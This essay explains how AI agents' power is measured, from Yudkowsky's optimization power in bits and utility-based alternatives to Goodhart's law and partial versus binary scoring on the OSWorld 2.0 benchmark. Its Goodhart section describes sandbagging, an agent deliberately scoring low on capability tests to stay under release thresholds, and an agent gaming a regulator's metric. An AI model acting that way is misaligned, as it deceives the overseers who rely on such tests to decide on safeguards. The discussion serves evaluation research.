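# Measuring how powerful an AI agent is, and how the measures mislead

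## What it means to measure an agent's power

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as writing and running code, sending messages or operating a web browser. A measure of an agent's power is a number, or at least a ranking, of how much the agent can get done. Theorists in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, have looked for a definition that fits any agent, from a chess program to natural selection. Developers, testing organisations and regulators use cruder quantities, such as scores on sets of tasks, the length of task a model can finish, or the amount of computation used to train it.

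All of these numbers depend on choices that someone makes before the agent acts: how to rank outcomes, which outcomes count as possible, and what to compare the agent with. A different choice changes the number even though the agent is the same. The number can also become misleading later, once people or agents start trying to change it.

### Who needs the number

Developers most need to measure a model's power when they decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two capability levels for three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability. If the capability is Critical, it must also have them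 during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model, according to the full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Someone therefore has to judge whether each model has reached either level. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the advice.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed a law that would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. He prefers this to a cap on computing power and would have a qualified agency set the thresholds, but he named no values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which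 covers models under the EU's AI Act, already depends on legal compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework does not. Compute is a proxy here, a quantity that people measure in place of the one they care about.

Restricting access is a separate decision. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 went to customers in general. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme.

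Other people only want to compare agents, or to follow one company's agents over time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. A claim about speed requires a scale whose steps are the same size from bottom to top. Saying which of two agents is ahead requires only a ranking, and a release rule requires only a threshold. Some decisions don't use a threshold at all. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, Amodei's stated reason was that safety measures had to keep up with the pace of development, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

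### Power, capability and effort

An agent's capability is what it can do across a stated range of tasks, regardless of its position in the world. Its power is what it can bring about in a given situation, with the resources and access it has and the opposition it faces. Two copies of one model have the same capability, but a copy with a company's passwords has much more power than one with only a blank chat window.

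People easily confuse intelligence with power. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (quoted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*). When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave much the same definition in conversation, someone replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concedes the point and adds that, by this definition, Stalin would have ranked above everyone. He argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that make large numbers of people cooperate. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel concludes that training models to be very good at coding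 and similar work does not give them much power.

Patel's evidence is about humans, and a reader replying under the essay objects that AI could be different. Thousands of near-identical copies of a model, the reader argues, could share a goal and pursue it together without first winning the loyalty that a politician depends on. The reader also argues that groups with more collective intelligence, and the opportunity to use it, have generally got their way. Neither offers data that would settle who is right about future AI. For measurement, though, the narrower half of Patel's point is enough. A coding score doesn't measure authority or access, so nobody can infer an agent's power from it without adding facts about the agent's situation.

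Effort is the computing time and energy an agent uses to find a good action, and the number of options it tries. A chess program that finds the winning move after examining a billion positions achieves the same result on the board as one that finds it after a thousand, but with more effort.

### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a formula in 2008 that later theorists have kept returning to. His idea was that a powerful agent steers the world into a small target, one that the world would hardly ever hit by itself. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gets from there to a number in four steps:

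1. Rank the possible outcomes from worse to better by the agent's own preferences. The ranking need not say by how much one outcome beats another.
2. Give each outcome the probability it would have if nothing were optimizing. This is the default distribution. In the simplest case the outcomes are finite in number and equally likely, so counting them is enough.
3. Take the outcome that the agent achieved, and add up the default probability of every outcome at least as good.
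4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of that sum.

In symbols, the optimization power of an agent that achieves outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the default distribution. The unit is the bit, and each further bit means a target half the size. The logarithm keeps the figures manageable, since the probabilities get absurdly small: someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million, as Yudkowsky had noted in an earlier post, *Optimization*. Logarithms also make independent tasks add up. An agent that hits a quarter of the outcomes in one task (2 bits) and an eighth in another (3 bits) has hit one thirty-second of the combinations, which is 5 bits.

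As an example of the formula, suppose the world can end up in one of eight states, X0 to X7, all equally likely by default, and the agent prefers higher-numbered states.

| State reached | States at least as good | Default probability | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | all eight | 1 | 0 bits |
| X4 | X4, X5, X6, X7 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| X6 | X6, X7 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| X7 | X7 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

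Now keep the agent and the result fixed at X6, and change only what the measurer supplies.

The score depends on how the agent ranks the states. If the agent prefers lower numbers, seven of the eight states are at least as good as X6, and the score drops from 2 bits to about 0.19. The measurer has to supply this ranking, and one who infers it from the result can credit any sequence of thirty coin flips with 30 bits by assuming the agent preferred that sequence to all others.

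The solution space, the set of outcomes that count as possible, matters just as much. If the measurer adds eight more states, equally likely and all worse than X0, then X6 is among the best two of sixteen and scores 3 bits, even though it is no harder to reach.

The remaining input is the reference class, which is what the result is compared with, in this case the world without the agent. If that world would have ended in X6 or X7 half the time anyway, the agent gets 1 bit. Yudkowsky uses the absence of optimization as his baseline, but he remarks that people judging a machine tend to start from whatever looks obvious to a human, so they give no credit for an obvious solution even if no chimpanzee could find it.

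One agent reaching one state has thus scored 0.19, 1, 2 and 3 bits, with correct arithmetic each time.

The formula also scores what happened in the agent's actual situation, so it measures something closer to power than to capability. In a comment on the post, the economist Robin Hanson noted that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, and asked what sets intelligence apart. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. Luck can also raise the score. A random draw reaches X7 one time in eight and scores 3 bits, so a single result is weak evidence of what the agent could do again.

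The measure does not account for effort. An agent that tries all eight states and keeps the best one gets the same score as an agent that goes straight to X7. A commenter on *Optimization* observed that exhaustive search is usually the best algorithm by such a measure. Another reader compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many peaks, which looks harder but earns the same number of bits if the two end points are equally improbable. Yudkowsky answered that this kind of difficulty depends on who is searching. To account for effort, he suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and called the result intelligence. Evolution does badly by that standard because it needed a global ecosystem of millions of species to get where it did. But the division is hard to carry out, because time, memory and money have no common unit and *Optimization* does not provide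 one.

Using the score as evidence also raises a statistical problem. *Measuring Optimization Power* treats the score as a measure of how unlikely the result would be without an optimizer, and hence how strongly it points to one. A commenter compared this to the misuse of p-values. Suppose any optimizer in the area is known to achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring without one. The objection is sound, because treating bits as evidence also requires knowing what results an optimizer would be likely to produce.

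Yudkowsky offered the formula as an ideal to approximate and did not expect anyone to compute exact values for real problems. Later theorists who did not want to commit to a single goal have averaged over many. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) averages how well an agent could do across a range of reward functions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) considers the highest probability the agent can give each event, averaged over all events. People making decisions about an actual model use proxies, which have their own weakness.

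### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, claimed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it to control the outcome. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes the idea more precise. Someone has a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, so they accept whatever scores above some cut-off on M. A Goodhart effect occurs when selecting on M in this way breaks down the statistical relationship between M and G. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen.

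*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone, even when no one cheats. If M is G plus random error, choosing the highest M also favors lucky errors. Suppose a buyer picks the top scorer out of fifty agents, and true ability and test error both follow bell curves of equal spread. If that agent scores 10 points above average, its expected ability is only 5 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect.

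*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to what it measures no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. A set of coding tasks that ranks weak agents well could fail in the same way, because the remaining differences among agents that solve nearly all of the tasks may come down to a few faulty ones.

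In the *causal* variant, the person in charge acts on the system and changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills raises scores on two tests and weakens the correlation between those scores. Similarly, a developer who trains an agent on the format of multiple-choice exams can raise its scores without making it more capable at work.

The *adversarial* variant involves another party with its own goals. An agent that recognised a capability test might deliberately do badly to stay under a release threshold. OpenAI calls this sandbagging, and in 2025 listed it among the risks it was still developing evaluations for.

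X6 had a different problem. Its score moved between 0.19 and 3 bits because the measurer changed the question, which can happen without anyone wanting a higher or lower figure. Disclosure helps a lot with this kind of error, since anyone who knows the ordering, the solution space and the default distribution can recalculate the score. But disclosure may do harm when the problem is a Goodhart effect. Selection can weaken the link between score and goal even if the inputs stay fixed, and in one of the adversarial cases that Manheim and Garrabrant model, the agent chooses its strategy after seeing which metric the regulator uses.

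The two kinds of error can also combine. When a company tries five sets of tasks and reports the most flattering result, pressure for a good score affects the measurer's choice of tasks. Pressure can also lower scores, because a developer who gains from a high score when selling an agent gains from a low one when facing a threshold of the kind Amodei proposes. The same test may therefore overstate an agent's power in an advertisement and understate it in a safety filing.

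## Choosing how outcomes are ranked

A score in bits needs a ranking of outcomes, and the measurer has to decide whose ranking to use. Yudkowsky meant the agent's own ranking. Developers who test an agent nearly always use theirs. If the task is to file an expense claim, for example, they rank outcomes with a correct claim above outcomes without one. A low score under that ranking doesn't show whether the agent couldn't file the claim or was aiming at something else. Scoring the agent by its own ranking would avoid this problem, but then someone has to work out what the agent wants.

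### Inferring a goal from behavior

Almost any behavior is optimal under some ranking of outcomes. As with the thirty coin flips, the measurer can give whatever happened the highest possible score by ranking it first. This works equally well for things that nobody would call agents. In *What is optimization power, formally?*, a 2014 discussion, a commenter remarks that a clock optimizes keeping time and a rock optimizes lying around and occasionally falling.

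Even a deliberate act can be interpreted as aiming at different outcomes. Yudkowsky imagines a person who saves the world by setting a switch to the right position, giving off one photon of waste heat in the process. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether another mind might see this person as a photon maximizer that hit the switch by accident.

Yudkowsky's answer is to treat the supposed goal as part of a message describing everything a system will do. The sender can list the events one by one, or can first state the system's goal and how powerful it is, and let the receiver work out much of the rest. We are justified in assuming a goal only if doing so makes the whole message shorter. For thirty random coin flips it doesn't, because specifying the desired string takes thirty bits and saves thirty.

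A coin that always lands heads passes this test, because "it wants heads" is a short message that predicts every flip. But "it always lands heads" is just as short and doesn't mention a goal. Yudkowsky therefore also requires that there be no better description without a goal. Describing something by its goal is most useful when its steps are hard to predict but the outcome isn't. Elsewhere he gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't guess the turn at any intersection, but he can predict where they will arrive.

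The message test also limits how often a tester can use the same evidence. The tester needs some of it to establish that there is an optimizer, some to find its goal and some to estimate its power, and only the rest can confirm the result. A tester who infers an agent's goal from ten runs and then reports its score on those same runs has counted the evidence twice, so the scoring should use fresh runs.

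But message length depends on the language used. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a long record of behavior but can change the result for a short one. A compact rule also need not be a goal in the ordinary sense. Someone could probably write down a quantity that a language model's internal computation minimizes without learning anything about what the characters the model plays are trying to do.

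### The same system with a harder goal

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, pointed out that even when the goal is known, the score depends on how ambitious it is. A system whose goal is to compose a brilliant sonnet has more optimization power than an otherwise identical system whose goal is to compose one while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy, although the second is plausibly more dangerous. A reader objected that the harder goal is a smaller target and so should get a higher score in bits, but this is true only if the system reaches it.

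How far the score falls depends on where the ranking places a near miss. Suppose a brilliant sonnet has a default probability of one in 2²⁰, and the system writes one on Earth. Under the modest goal, it scores 20 bits. If the ambitious goal ranks everything short of Andromeda equally, as failure, then every possible outcome is at least as good as the actual one, and the system scores 0 bits. If the ambitious goal ranks an Earth sonnet above no sonnet, the system keeps almost all 20 bits, because the outcomes that beat an Earth sonnet are so improbable that they add almost nothing to the sum.

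An all-or-nothing ranking can also cap the score. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads on its next flip. The AI can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors around a star) to power its checks that the coin is gone.

Easy goals can also get very high scores. Another commenter compared two tasks whose output is a string of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may differ, so only two strings qualify, all zeros or all ones, and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string has to play as a pleasant song. Success scores lower because far more strings qualify, even though the song is much harder to produce and a few lines of code solve the first task. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see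 the short program at once. A searcher that tried random strings and was told only whether each one was right would find the first task harder.

### What an ordering leaves out

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, which matters when an agent takes risks. Utilities are numbers that rank gambles as well as outcomes. The agent prefers the gamble with the higher average, or expected, utility. Suppose there are three outcomes, equally likely by default, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and the other gives an equal chance of the worst or the best.

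*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post from May 2023, scores an action with uncertain results by averaging the bits of its possible outcomes. In an example with three outcomes, a safe action guarantees the middle one, and a gamble gives an even chance of the worst or the best. Two of the three outcomes are at least as good as the middle one, so the safe action scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. The gamble scores 0 bits for the worst outcome and 1.58 for the best, which averages 0.79. The gamble therefore scores higher, even though its expected utility is 2 and the safe action's is 3.

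Doing nothing leaves the default distribution in place, with an expected utility of 2.33 and an average of 0.72 bits. Compared with doing nothing, the gamble lowers expected utility but scores more bits on average, while the safe action raises expected utility but scores fewer.

The reversal comes from averaging the bits as if they were utilities. In bits, the worst, middle and best outcomes are worth 0, 0.58 and 1.58, so the step from middle to best counts for more than the step from worst to middle. To the agent, however, the step from worst to middle is worth three times as much as the step from middle to best. The bit values depend on the default probabilities and on how the agent ranks the outcomes, but not on how strongly it prefers one to another.

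Alex Altair, who works on the theory of optimization, had noticed the loss in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). He imagined two optimizers that reach the same utility with the same share of outcomes above them. If the outcomes one optimizer missed are vastly better, its result looks less impressive, but its score in bits doesn't change. Ties also cause trouble. If the middle utility in the example rises from 3 toward 4, the best outcome keeps its 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, and then drops to 0.58.

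Yudkowsky proposed a partial remedy in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Someone who knows the agent's utility function can rank whole plans by expected utility and calculate how improbable it is that a random plan would do as well. This ranks the safe action above the gamble, but the measurer has to invent a probability distribution over plans. Armstrong found that the natural choice, spreading probability evenly over every possible mixture of outcomes, gives infinitely many bits to a plan that guarantees the best outcome.

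### Measures built on utilities

Utilities have no natural zero or unit. An agent whose utilities are 0, 3 and 4 makes the same choices as one whose utilities are 10, 16 and 18, so a sound measure shouldn't change when someone doubles all the utilities or adds ten to them. The table applies five proposals to the example. Their scales differ, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

| Measure | Middle outcome for certain | Even gamble on the extremes | A requirement it fails |
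|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | 0.58 | 0.79 | Higher expected utility should score higher |
| Altair's rate of change | 0.29 | −0.14 | The zero of utility shouldn't matter |
| Share of utility above the worst outcome | 0 | 0.40 | Higher expected utility should score higher |
| Wentworth's description length, in bits saved | 0.67 | −0.33 | The unit of utility shouldn't matter |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | 0.14 | −0.02 | A mixture of actions should score the average of its parts |

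Altair wanted a measure that is positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant optimization power to mean exponential growth in expected utility, since optimizers tend to improve themselves. Dividing the rate of change of expected utility by its current size achieves both. For a single action, the equivalent is the gain over the default divided by the size of the default, which for the safe action is 0.67 divided by 2.33, or 0.29. But if someone adds 10 to every utility, that score falls to 0.05. Altair argued that utility may have a true zero, the state of having no resources, in which nothing can optimize anything. That is a large assumption to make for the sake of a formula, and Altair himself was uneasy about the formula's absolute value and about how it grows without limit near zero.

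*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome. The score is then minus the logarithm of the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Changing the zero or the unit of the utility scale no longer affects the score. However, the middle outcome gets no credit, because it and the best outcome together supply all the utility above the minimum. The score also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Adding an impossible one with a utility of −1,000 raises the best outcome's score from 0.81 bits to 1.58. Under the post's definition, the score rises toward Yudkowsky's as the added outcome gets worse, and the information about utilities is gradually lost. The post instead says that such an addition can push the score arbitrarily low. The objection holds either way, since an impossible outcome shouldn't affect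 the score.

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) relates utility to data compression. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to states that are more likely under some model of the world. If a finished house is more likely under the model than a pile of lumber, it takes fewer bits to describe, so building the house shortens the description. Wentworth shows that any utility function corresponds to such a model when the number of states is finite. If each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 to the power of its utility, maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected description length. In the example, the weights are 1, 8 and 16, so the code lengths are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The safe action needs one bit less than the gamble on average, which equals the difference between their expected utilities. Doubling the utilities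 doubles this difference to two bits without changing the agent's preferences. Wentworth notes that the scale is arbitrary, which does no harm to his aim of finding a better foundation for the theory of agents. But a measure of power based on description length would depend on the scale chosen for the utilities.

Scott Garrabrant, co-author of the paper on Goodhart's law, suggested starting from disturbance, meaning how far an action shifts the probabilities of outcomes, whatever anyone's goals. The optimization in an action is then the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an equally good expected result. In symbols,

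OP = min D(p‖q), over every distribution q whose expected utility is at least the action's,

where p is the default distribution and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in bits of how far apart two distributions are. Forcing the middle outcome to happen is a drastic change. But moving half of the worst outcome's probability to the best one, which gives probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, also yields an expected utility of 3. No smaller disturbance does, and it costs 0.14 bits, so that is all the safe action earns. When an action lowers expected utility, as the gamble does, the score is minus the smallest disturbance needed to get back to where things stood.

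Garrabrant's measure ranks the actions correctly and doesn't depend on the zero or the unit, but it doesn't give each outcome a score that a tester could average. An action that guarantees the best outcome scores infinity, and one that guarantees the middle outcome scores 0.14 bits. An action with an even chance of either outcome scores about 0.59 bits, although the average of those two scores is infinite. A tester who sees one result can't score it without knowing what else the action might have led to.

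### Six requirements and what satisfies them

The writers of the May 2023 post returned to the question that August and set down formally what a measure of an action should do:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score alone.
3. So does adding a constant to them.
4. An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
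5. Of two actions, the one with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. A probabilistic mixture of two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.

They proved that a measure meets all six only if it has the form

OP = a × (expected utility under the action − expected utility by default),

where a is a positive scale factor that can depend on the default distribution and the utility function.

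The proof begins with the sixth requirement, that a mixture scores the average of its parts. This means each outcome must have a score, and an action's score is the expected value of its outcomes' scores. These outcome scores form a utility function, and the fifth requirement ensures that this function ranks every gamble as the agent's original one does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero and unit. The fourth requirement fixes the zero at the default, which leaves only the unit open. The second and third requirements ensure that the unit doesn't depend on which version of the agent's utilities the measurer started with.

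For example, the unit could be the utility gap between the worst and best outcomes, in which case the safe action scores 0.17 and the gamble −0.08. If the unit is instead the gap between the middle and best outcomes, they score 0.67 and −0.33. Whatever the unit, the safe action's gain is twice as large as the gamble's loss.

The six requirements in this so-called impossibility result are consistent with one another. They conflict with a seventh, informal requirement that the measure be interesting, as Shannon's information is more interesting than the probabilities it comes from. The paper presents the result as only moderately strong evidence against finding such a measure, since a cleverer rule for the scale factor might still prove useful. The result is less disappointing for someone testing agents, because a tester who knows the agent's utilities and the probabilities involved can report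 the gain in expected utility, as long as they state the unit.

One reader raised a more basic objection to the fifth requirement, using the example of a person who wants income and can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, but the robbery may be harder to pull off, so the reader asked why the robbery should count as less optimization. The reply was that one may want to credit only useful optimization. The objection concerns how hard a result was to get, while the reply concerns how much the agent wanted it, and no single number will measure both.

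### Whether optimization needs utilities

Altair has since moved away from utilities. In his comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he says that optimization is just a state moving up an ordering. In natural selection, mutations arise and some die out; gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, follows a slope downward. Neither process involves weighing one gamble against another, as an agent must. For example, if five states are ranked A to E from worst to best, an agent may have to choose either a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. It can't decide without some number for how much better E is than D.

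*Order-theoretic optimization* defends the ordering view by arguing that theorems with fewer assumptions apply to more real systems. It concedes that although an ordering shows whether a system is moving toward higher-ranked outcomes, comparing how strongly two systems do so usually requires more structure, such as a probability measure or a utility function.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) further argues that ranks don't add up over time, so there is no obvious total for an agent that lets things get worse for a while and then more than makes up for it. Requiring every step to be an improvement would rule that agent out. Numbering the ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on would allow an average, but only by pretending that the gaps between ranks are equal. Altair answers that one should look only at the final state. That deals with time but not with chance, and he says he has worked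 entirely in deterministic settings. If the measurer converts ranks to bits and averages them, the bits serve as values again, as in the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4.

A ranking of outcomes and a default distribution are enough to score one known result. But tests of AI agents average over many tasks, and often over repeated runs. A tester who averages scores this way is using utilities, even if no one has written them down.

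### Full or partial credit

A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, usually ranks outcomes by a rule about credit for unfinished work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab, reports results with and without partial credit. It consists of 108 long computer tasks, such as submitting a reimbursement claim by piecing together receipts, bank records and emails. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The grader checks the final state of the computer against a list of checkpoints, 27.25 per task on average.

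*RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore new environments, writes out the two scores. If task i earns credit sᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N.

Binary and partial scores are both average utilities. Binary scoring gives a finished task a utility of 1 and an unfinished task 0, even if it lacks only one checkpoint. Partial scoring uses the credit earned on each task as its utility.

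Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in its best configuration, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, which means it earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. Snorkel AI, a company that supported the benchmark, runs a leaderboard called *OSWorld 2.0*. By late November 2026, the leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort with 44.33% of tasks completed and a partial score of 77.67%. It also lists the same model at the same effort with scores of 31.43% and 68.31%, and doesn't explain the difference.

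Ranking by partial score instead of by tasks completed can change which agent is ahead. On Snorkel AI's list, Claude Opus 5 completes more tasks at high effort than at extra-high effort (36.89% against 33.33%) but has a lower partial score (68.92% against 73.11%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows a similar reversal. It completes 9.3% of tasks at medium effort and 8.3% at maximum, a difference of only one task out of 108, while its partial score is 33.9% at medium and 41.5% at maximum. At the middle of three limits on the number of steps, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both complete 13% of tasks, but their partial scores differ by almost ten points.

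Yuan and colleagues added partial credit because pass-or-fail grading can't distinguish an agent that made no progress from one that missed only the last check. They still use full completion as their main measure. On the longest tasks, full completion falls toward zero while partial scores stay high, so partial credit alone would hide how rarely an agent finishes a task. Publishers of the same results also differ on which measure to use. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts full completion, while Steel's *OSWorld 2.0* ranks models by partial score.

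Partial credit also depends on how the grader's designer divides a task into checkpoints. An agent that passes nine of ten equally weighted checkpoints, missing only the final verification, gets 90%. If the designer splits the verification into five checkpoints, the same work earns nine out of fourteen, or 64%. In *OSWorld 2.0*, human annotators review whether the weights are balanced. This guards against gross distortion, but the review still depends on their judgment of what each part is worth.

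The checkpoints can also miss what the user wanted. Yuan and colleagues describe a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a grader that checks only the waypoints could give credit for a driving route. The ranking also excludes safety, because a separate audit covers it, so an agent that finishes a task recklessly can score as well as one that finishes it carefully.

Whether full completion or partial credit is the better measure depends on who would finish or correct the agent's work. A visa application with one wrong field may be worthless to an applicant who submits it unread, so full completion is the right measure for that use. If a clerk checks every form and corrects the occasional error, partial credit comes closer to measuring the time saved. The same applies to tests of dangerous capabilities. An agent that completes nine-tenths of a cyberattack gets zero under binary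 scoring, which would mislead a developer if a human attacker could do the rest.

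## Choosing the set of possible solutions

Even after the ranking is fixed, the score in bits depends on which outcomes it covers. Suppose an agent has to print a whole number, zero or higher, and prefers smaller numbers. It prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, 0 is the best of 10¹⁰ possible outputs, so the agent scores log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33 bits. If the printer has room for twenty digits, the same output scores about 66 bits. The score rises because there are more outputs worse than 0, even though printing 0 is no harder.

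Finding the smallest prime above a million works the same way. The answer is 1,000,003, and an agent that checks the numbers in order finds it on the third try. If answers have to be below a billion, one in about 999 million is right, and the agent scores 29.9 bits. If the limit is a trillion, it scores 39.9 bits for the same three checks. If the measurer counts only primes as possible answers, either score drops by between four and five bits.

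Many real tasks have no natural limit on the set of possible solutions. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of compressing the human genome into a short program. Raising the maximum program size from one gigabyte to ten probably makes no difference to the search, but it adds 72 billion bits to the score if every program is equally likely by default.

### Adding worse outcomes and better ones

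Some comparisons survive a change in the solution space. Suppose a second, less careful agent prints 999.

| What the printer allows | Score for 0 | Score for 999 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | 33.2 bits | 23.3 bits | 10.0 bits |
| Twenty digits | 66.4 bits | 56.5 bits | 10.0 bits |
| Ten digits and a minus sign | 1.0 bit | 1.0 bit | almost none |

Adding outcomes that are worse than both results raises both scores equally, so the gap between them stays the same. Adding outcomes that are better than both shrinks the gap. If the outputs can include a minus sign, about half of them are better than either 0 or 999, and the two agents' scores differ by less than a millionth of a bit. The measurer therefore needs to know whether the better outcomes were available. If the minus key is broken, someone has to decide whether negative numbers still count, and the first agent scores 1 bit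 if they do and 33 bits if they don't.

Changing the solution space can't put the worse result ahead on a single task, but it can change which agent has the higher total over several pass-or-fail tasks, because a failure scores 0 bits however large the space is. Suppose one agent finds the prime but fails a chess puzzle worth 35 bits, and another solves the puzzle but doesn't find the prime. The second agent leads by 35 bits to 29.9 if the limit for the prime is a billion, and trails by 35 to 39.9 if the limit is a trillion.

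### Small targets and hard problems

A high score means the target is small compared with the space, but a small target can be easy to hit. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compares two problems. In the first, the agent gets two numbers, x and z, and has to find the y for which x + y = z. In the second, x is a Boolean formula, which joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and y is a setting of all the variables. The agent has to find a y that gives the formula a required value.

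Suppose y is 300 binary digits long in both problems and only one y works. A random guess has one chance in 2³⁰⁰ of being right, so solving either problem scores 300 bits. Subtraction solves the first problem at once. The second is a case of Boolean satisfiability, for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. Such a method would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check, including many in scheduling and codebreaking. The commenter objects that a desk calculator gets the same score as a program that could solve all these problems quickly.

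As with the strings of 10 million bits, the scores are a fair guide to difficulty only for an agent that guesses blindly. An agent that can read the problem may have a better method, depending on the problem's structure, which the number of possible solutions doesn't measure.

### Gambles and infinite spaces

An agent's actions often have uncertain results, so the measurer might want to count gambles as possible outcomes. Take the eight equally likely states X0 to X7 again, with utilities from 0 to 7. If only the states count as outcomes, X6 scores 2 bits. An even gamble between X4 and X7 also averages 2 bits, although its expected utility is 5.5, which is lower than X6's utility of 6.

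Suppose the space instead contains every possible gamble over the eight states, with the default probability spread evenly across them, and the gambles are ranked by expected utility. Only one gamble in 5,040 has an expected utility of 6 or more, so X6 for certain scores 12.3 bits. The even gamble scores 8.2 bits, which correctly ranks it below X6 for certain. But X7 for certain gets the infinite score that Armstrong found, because no other gamble is as good and a single point in this continuous space has a default probability of zero.

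One reply is that no real agent can be certain of an outcome. That avoids the infinity, but the score still grows without limit as the agent gets closer to certainty. An agent that reaches X7 except for a one-in-a-thousand chance of X6 scores 82 bits, and if that chance is one in a million, it scores 152. The score therefore depends mostly on how small the measurer believes the risk to be. The measurer also can't go back to averaging the scores of the separate states, because any gamble with even the slightest chance of X7 would then have an infinite average, even if it gave X0 in every other case.

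Counting fails completely when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose an agent wants the largest whole number it can get, and it gets a million. Only finitely many numbers are worse, so the share of numbers at least as good is 1, and the agent scores 0 bits. It would also score 0 for a trillion. An agent that prefers small numbers would score infinity whatever number it got.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that default probabilities can still give a finite score when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. But those outcomes can't all be equally likely, so the measurer has to give some a higher probability than others, and the score depends on that choice. If the default chance of getting at least n is 1/2^n, the chance that a fair coin lands heads n times in a row, then getting a million scores a million bits. If the default chance is 1/n, the same result scores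 about 20 bits.

A continuous scale with limits at both ends causes less trouble. If an agent wants a number close to 1, and all numbers between 0 and 1 are equally likely, then 0.999 scores about 10 bits and only exactly 1 scores infinitely many bits. However, if the measuring instrument divides the range into a thousand equal steps, the highest possible score is about 10 bits.

### Attempts to fix the space

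The simplest fix is to score all agents on one fixed space. The reader who compared a single hill with many peaks suggested testing optimizers on the same class of landscapes and averaging their scores. A program that only climbs would often stop on a low hill, while one that can cross valleys would find the highest peak, so their averages would differ. Fixing the space also prevents extra bad outcomes from favoring one agent's result over another's on the same landscape. But someone has to choose the landscapes, and if nearly all of them have a single hill, the two programs will have almost the same average.

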